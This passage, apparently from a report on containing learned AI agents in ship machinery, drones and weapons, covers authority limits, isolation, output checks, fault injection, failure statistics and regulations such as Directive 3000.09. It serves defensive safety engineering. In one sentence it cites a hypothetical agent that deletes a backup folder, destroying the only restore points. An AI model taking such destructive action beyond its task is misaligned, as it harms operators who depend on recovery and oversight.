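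In He and Yu's panel for cloud computers, each vote contains a digital fingerprint of the proposed change and of the evidence for it, along with a number identifying the system's state when the vote was cast. The panel's gate can therefore refuse an approval given for a different proposal or an earlier state. On a ship, for example, permission given while a tank was empty to open a valve would no longer count once the tank had been filled.

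Xie and colleagues put their barrier between the agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims that it has already confirmed. It passes on those that follow from confirmed ones, returns those that contradict them, and treats the rest as doubtful. The designer chooses how many doubtful claims to verify. In tests with planted errors, some of them worded to sound authoritative, the results were:

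| Protection | Runs whose final result avoided the error | Word fragments processed per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Barrier, doubtful claims passed on with a label | 89% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Barrier, doubtful claims from central agents verified | 93% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Barrier, all doubtful claims verified | 94% | 57,610 | 218 |

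The last step nearly doubles the computation for a gain of one percentage point. The most informative test left the barrier's detection running but stopped it from blocking messages. Detection alone barely helped, with 3.1 percent of runs avoiding the error compared with 2.2 percent without any protection.

Two or three minutes is far too long for engine commands, which still need a simple gate in ordinary code.

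### Requirements for a ship's machinery network

For a learned agent that adjusts engines, pumps and valves, containment comes down to five requirements, each with a price.

1. *Authority limits.* The agent may request only named actions within set ranges, such as an engine speed between 60 and 100 revolutions per minute, changing by at most 2 per minute. If the crew would notice a wrong trend within ten minutes, the agent can shift the speed by no more than 20 before someone steps in. It must have no back door, such as permission to edit the calibration values that another controller reads. It also needs to stay away from backups. He and Yu describe a hypothetical agent that frees disk space by deleting a folder named "active", which holds the only current restore points. The price is that the agent can't make large, fast changes in an emergency, so the crew or a conventional controller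 has to.

2. *Isolation.* The agent runs on its own computer, receives measurements over a one-way link and sends commands through a guardian that allows, say, one per second. This requires extra hardware and cabling, and people to maintain them. It also adds some delay.

3. *Output checks.* Ordinary code outside the agent's region compares every command with the machine's limits and with at least one measurement the agent can't alter. Before engine power rises, for instance, the code confirms that cooling water is flowing. The ship pays for additional sensors and for false refusals. At one command per second, a false-refusal rate of 0.1 percent blocks 86 good commands a day.

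4. *Traceable data.* Every stored value carries its time, its source (a sensor, a person or an agent) and a list of the values it was calculated from. When a sensor turns out to be faulty, software can find and withdraw everything that depended on it. The agent's own estimates stay out of training data until a measurement or a person confirms them. This takes storage and, more painfully, changes to every program that writes to the database. Older instruments send bare numbers, so another device has to add the labels.

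5. *Restart from a known state.* The ship keeps an approved copy of the agent's model, instructions and settings where the agent can't write. After a fault, the agent restarts from that copy with an empty context and only confirmed data, and the software sets aside the input that came just before the fault so that the agent doesn't read it again. Yu and colleagues tested a small version of this repair. They disabled part of what some agents in a group did, then restored the original instructions of the one agent their model pointed to. Accuracy rose from about 17 to 31 percent, almost the 32 percent of an undamaged group. A restart also erases things that were true, such as the fact that a pump is open for repair, so somebody has to enter them again while a fallback runs the machinery.

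### What isolation gives up

One objection is that these limits defeat the purpose of putting the agent on the network. An agent saves fuel by combining engine load, speed, weather and route, so restricting what it can reach reduces how much it can save. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the arrangement with the extra path did about 16 times better than the others, which suggests that connections can even make a system more robust.

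But that extra path only carried information and gave no agent any new power to act. A designer can therefore let an agent read widely while strictly limiting what it writes. Errors in a shared input can still do damage, and Zhou and colleagues found that a spare path did not help when the same fault reached every path. A second feed should therefore come from a different sensor.

An agent that sends a slow, checked command to each engine might save less fuel than one that could trim both many times a second. Suppose the extra saving is worth 3,650 a year and an error that spreads to both engines costs 100,000. The closer integration of the two engines is then worthwhile only if it raises the yearly probability of such an error by less than 3.65 percentage points. A ferry company might accept that risk in open water. A navy would put the loss far higher, which reduces the acceptable increase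 to a fraction of a percentage point, and nobody can yet measure a learned agent's failure rate that precisely.

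## Testing and approving failure behaviour

Dangerous inputs are too rare in ordinary operation for engineers to learn about them by waiting, so testers supply them on purpose, a method called *fault injection*. They run the system on a bench, in a simulator or on the real machine, corrupt one input at a chosen moment, and record what happens.

### How a fault-injection test works

The testers first need to know what the agent assumes about its inputs. Zheng and colleagues recommend writing a contract for each learned component. It lists the assumptions, such as a minimum sensor quality or a maximum delay, and the properties that the outputs should then have. Each assumption suggests a test in which somebody breaks it. For an agent that sets a ship's engine speed, the tests might include these:

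| Input fault | What the testers do | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Unplug the shaft-speed sensor for ten seconds | The gate blocks new commands within a second, and the engine holds a moderate speed |
| Delayed | Hold every message for five seconds | The age check rejects the messages |
| Corrupted | Report the cooling water as 20° colder than it is | A comparison with a second sensor raises an alarm before the engine overheats |
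| Conflicting | Report a valve as open on one channel and closed on another | The agent changes nothing that depends on the valve, and the crew sees both readings |

In each run, the testers measure whether the system detected the fault, how long it took, and what state the machine ended up in. A system can detect a fault correctly and still fail the test because the alarm came too late. If a fault causes damage after eight seconds, and the machine needs one second to react and five to slow down, an alarm after three seconds is a second too late. The testers should also define the acceptable end state beforehand. A drone boat that ends up idling passes if it only has to stop, but not if it also has to keep out of other vessels' way.

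Some test runs should contain no fault, to show how often the system raises a false alarm. Kraishan's language-model agents often reported problems in such runs, and although some of these reports were correct, their frequency makes the agents' high detection rate for open errors less impressive than it looks. Testers also have to confirm that the intended fault occurred. In *Alpha*'s robot experiments, the position data arrived with a much shorter delay than the testers had set.

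With 20 inputs, four types of fault, five durations and ten operating conditions, there are 4,000 possible tests of a single fault. Testing faults on two inputs at once, with the same duration for both, adds another 152,000. A simulator can run that many, but it leaves out part of the real machine's behaviour. In Jäger and colleagues' work, the real robot strayed much further from its path than the simulated one did with the same setting. A sensible compromise is to run every test in simulation and repeat the worst cases on the real machine.

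Developers shouldn't see all of the test faults in advance. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes a problem with testing detectors of unfamiliar inputs, which is that once engineers can collect such an input, they usually want to train on it, and then it is no longer unfamiliar. The report therefore suggests keeping some unfamiliar inputs out of training and having a separate team run the tests with data it collects itself. For the same reason, the most informative result for Suh and colleagues' retrained robot policy was its 53 percent success rate with a frozen camera, because the only camera fault in its training was black images.

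### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a system mishandles a certain fault with probability p. It then passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which such a run of luck would have a probability of only 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 ÷ n when n is large.

The bounds in the table change how several of the experiments on learned controllers can be interpreted. They assume that the runs in each set are independent. For the row with one failure, the bound is calculated from the probability of at most one failure in ten runs.

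| Experiment | Runs | Failures | Highest failure rate the result allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jäger and colleagues: neural network with monitor, outdoors | 3 | 0 | 63% |
| Suh and colleagues: real arm, working cameras | 10 | 0 | 26% |
| Suh and colleagues: real arm, scene camera black | 10 | 1 | 39% |
| Jang and colleagues: retrained policies given empty, vague or random text | 1,800 | 0 | 0.17% |

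A system that fails more often than it succeeds could still produce three clean runs on a real robot. The 1,800 runs are far better evidence, but a robot that received one meaningless instruction an hour could still carry out an unrequested task about every 25 days. These bounds apply only to conditions like those in the test, and Jang and colleagues' runs all took place in simulated kitchens.

### Why operating experience is not enough

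The same reasoning works for hours of use. If accidents of some kind occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of none in n hours is exp(−λn). Setting this to 5 percent gives an upper bound of

λ = ln 20 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n.

Before the accident at Hill, F-35s had flown more than 600,000 hours without a known case of a wake disrupting the air data so badly. That record supported only an upper bound on the rate of 3 ÷ 600,000, or five in a million per hour. At that rate, a fleet flying 100,000 hours a year would have such an accident every two years on average.

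Safety targets are often much lower. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, uses four *safety integrity levels*. The National Academies give traffic lights as an example of level 1 and an aircraft's fly-by-wire flight controls as an example of level 4. For functions in continuous use, each level has a maximum rate of dangerous failures:

| Target | Maximum rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed to show it |
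|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Level 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| Level 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Level 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| Usual aviation target for catastrophic failures | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |

By this measure, the F-35's record before Hill would have supported only level 1. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 300 hours a year, would need 10,000 years to collect three billion hours. The hours would also all have to come from the same system in the same conditions. Retraining an agent creates a new system, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

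Fault injection shortens the wait because it separates two quantities:

rate of dangerous failures = rate of bad inputs × probability of mishandling one.

Suppose a sensor freezes once in 10,000 hours, and the system correctly handles all 3,000 injected freezes. The probability of mishandling a freeze is below 1 in 1,000, so the rate of dangerous failures from this cause is below one in 10 million per hour. Showing this by waiting for freezes to occur naturally would take 30 million hours. Showing a rate below one in a billion per hour would take 300,000 injected freezes, which could be run in a simulator.

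The calculation is accurate only if the testers know how often the sensor really freezes and the injected freezes resemble the real ones. It also covers only faults that the testers thought of. Before the F-35 crash at Eielson, for example, a test would have revealed the danger only if somebody had thought of ice holding the struts compressed in flight.

### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention, and semi-autonomous weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. A weapon must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input".

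However, the weapon has to detect that it is outside its limits. If its position reading freezes inside the permitted area, it may not detect that it has left. The directive therefore specifies what the weapon should do after it detects the problem, but detecting the problem is harder than deciding how to respond.

The testing rules call for realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and for retesting after changes. Before the department fields a weapon that needs senior approval, officials must also verify that somebody is monitoring for changes in the weapon's environment, data inputs and use. The directive doesn't mention fault injection, but an obvious way to comply is to inject the causes listed in its definition of failure, such as jamming, false signals, coding errors and poor communications.

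The directive exempts unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapons, so it doesn't cover an unarmed drone boat that idles in a shipping lane. Even for weapons, the duty to minimise failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so it isn't meant to prevent a loss of propulsion like the Yorktown's.

The directive binds the department's own organisations. Some weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive that review for urgent military need, but the waiver clause doesn't cover the testing rules. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to report waivers to Congress, with their reasons and expected duration.

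The January 2023 version of these rules was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. Anyone relying on the 2023 wording should check whether a revision has replaced it.

According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum also requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Contracts must prevent vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. This protects commanders from losing a system during an operation, but it could delay a vendor that discovers a dangerous fault and wants to switch its agent off.

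Congress may go further. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. It would require "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control". In engineering, a fail-safe system enters a safe state when it fails, but a weapon under manual control may still be in an unsafe state. The bill would also create a repository for failures and near misses. It was not law when Liang wrote, and the House version was less specific.

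### Other standards and guidance

Directive 3000.09 also refers to Military Standard 882E, the US military's general method for system safety. The standard rates most hazards by combining their severity and probability. Engineers can't estimate the probability of a software failure as they can for a worn part, so the standard grades software by the severity of the possible harm and how much control the software has. The highest grade calls for code analysis as well as thorough testing. Code analysis reveals little about a neural network, so engineers have to rely more on testing.

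Civil aviation has no finished standard for learned components. The engineering bodies SAE and EUROCAE are still developing one together, according to Grosvenor and colleagues, who summarise the draft and the guidance from European and American aviation regulators as placing a learned component behind an independent monitor, with hard limits and human oversight.

Their abstract goes further and states that nuclear, aviation and national-security guidance "now requires this pattern". That is too strong, because the paper describes its sources as including concept papers, roadmaps, a proposed rule and an unfinished standard. MSBAI also has a product built on the same pattern. The European guidance on machine learning is a concept paper, so it indicates what the regulator is likely to expect but doesn't bind manufacturers as a certification rule does.

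Cars have two main safety standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor, and ISO 21448 covers a system that works as intended but meets a situation beyond its abilities, or that people misuse in a foreseeable way. A perception model that mistakes an unfamiliar vehicle for a shadow falls under ISO 21448, because nothing in it has broken. A frozen camera falls under ISO 26262, but the model's reaction to the frozen picture also falls under ISO 21448, so a test plan has to combine the two. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, adds guidance on AI. These documents are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes them compulsory.

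In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from several other countries published nonbinding guidance on AI in industrial control. It advises operators to keep people in charge and plan for the AI's failure. Grosvenor and colleagues report that the US nuclear regulator, in a 2024 assessment, expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety. The assessment lists rare inputs and the lack of a *test oracle*, a way of knowing the right answer for a given test, among the difficulties with AI. Without a test oracle, testers can inject a fault but can't tell whether the response was correct. The assessment isn't a regulation either.

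### Two American reviews

The National Academies found in 2025 that current learned components "fall short of safety-critical standards". Training usually minimises the average error, so it can reduce accuracy in rare situations for a small gain in common ones. The committee recommends dividing the intended operating conditions into scenarios, such as merging onto a motorway in rain, and setting a separate accuracy target for each. A system should also act more cautiously when it is uncertain. For example, a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down until it can.

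Better models may have reduced the error rates since then, but they don't solve another problem the committee found. Engineers use examples they already have to estimate how well a detector recognises unfamiliar inputs, and nobody can check before deployment that these examples represent the unfamiliar inputs it will meet. Every fault-injection test has the same limitation.

GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) examines the US Navy's uncrewed boats, submarines and aircraft. Its three main findings concern organisation, according to *GAO*, an article on the audit in The Maritime Executive. Changes of leadership and priorities made it hard to pursue specific goals. Uncrewed systems competed with crewed ones for money, and no office was dedicated to the technologies that all of them needed. The Navy also set detailed requirements before it had developed the technology.

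GAO completed the classified version in March 2025, two months before the first of that year's drone-boat failures, so the audit can't explain them. Its second finding is still relevant because no single boat programme has much reason to pay for shared technology, such as a standard way for a stalled boat to broadcast its position. The Navy agreed with the findings and in late 2025 moved about 200 projects into one organisation.

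In its third finding, GAO favours developing systems in repeated small steps. This suits software well but complicates safety testing, because test results from one version are weaker evidence about the next. The Navy can address this by letting capabilities change freely while requiring every version to pass a fixed set of failure tests.

The people who use the ships also need a say in those tests. In a separate report on ship testing, GAO found that Navy policy doesn't ensure that organisations representing the fleet consistently take part in test planning. Sailors are likely to know which sensors stick and which data fields people fill in wrongly, so planners who leave them out will probably miss some realistic faults.

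### Should approval stop at verified limits?

*Verified limits* are the conditions and commands for which tests or proofs have shown that a system behaves acceptably. A drone boat might be approved to travel at up to 10 knots, in daylight, in waves below one metre. Outside those limits, ordinary code would hand control to a fallback or stop the boat.

The main argument for such limits is that they make adequate testing possible. A team cannot test a boat in every sea, but it can cover one speed range and one type of weather fairly thoroughly. The National Academies similarly conclude that learned components need verified accuracy throughout the conditions in which they operate. Limits on speed also reduce the harm from whatever the testers missed, since a boat at 10 knots has a quarter of the kinetic energy it would have at 20.

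Operating limits are worth having, though they can offer less protection than they seem to. The National Academies point out that new kinds of objects appear even inside the intended conditions. The system also has to recognise when it has left those conditions, and a learned model used to detect fog will sometimes be wrong. These are good reasons to base limits on things that simple sensors can measure, such as speed, depth and time of day.

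Another objection is that caution has drawbacks. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Bondar and Mande argue that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is already learning from autonomous systems in combat. They also say that most uncrewed machines depend on a continuous link to an operator and become useless when an enemy cuts it. A rule that always requires an operator's answer would keep that weakness. But they propose experimenting in training exercises that the US military controls, and an exercise area with known boundaries is a limit. Their argument therefore supports widening the limits faster more than abolishing them.

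A better argument against very strict approval is statistical. Suppose a conventional controller causes ten accidents per million hours and a learned agent would cause four. A regulator demands 300,000 hours without an accident, which would show that the agent's rate is below ten per million hours. The agent would average 1.2 accidents in that time, so its chance of having none is exp(−1.2), or 30 percent. The regulator would therefore reject the agent 70 percent of the time, even though it is safer than the conventional controller.

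A longer trial that tolerates some accidents is fairer. The regulator could allow up to eight accidents in 1.5 million hours. The better agent would average six accidents over that period and pass about 85 percent of the time, while an agent no better than the old controller would average at least 15 and pass less than 4 percent of the time. However, if the agent were much worse than expected, people would be hurt before the trial ended, so the regulator also needs a rule for stopping early.

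Such a trial is much easier to defend inside limits where a fallback can recover from most mistakes. It also produces evidence sooner if the testers count fallback takeovers instead of waiting for accidents. If the fallback took over once every 100 hours, 10,000 hours of operation would produce about 100 cases. The testers can inject the recorded input from each case into the next version of the agent. The regulator can then raise the boat's speed limit from 10 knots to 12 after a new round of fault tests at the higher speed, and lower it again if takeovers increase.
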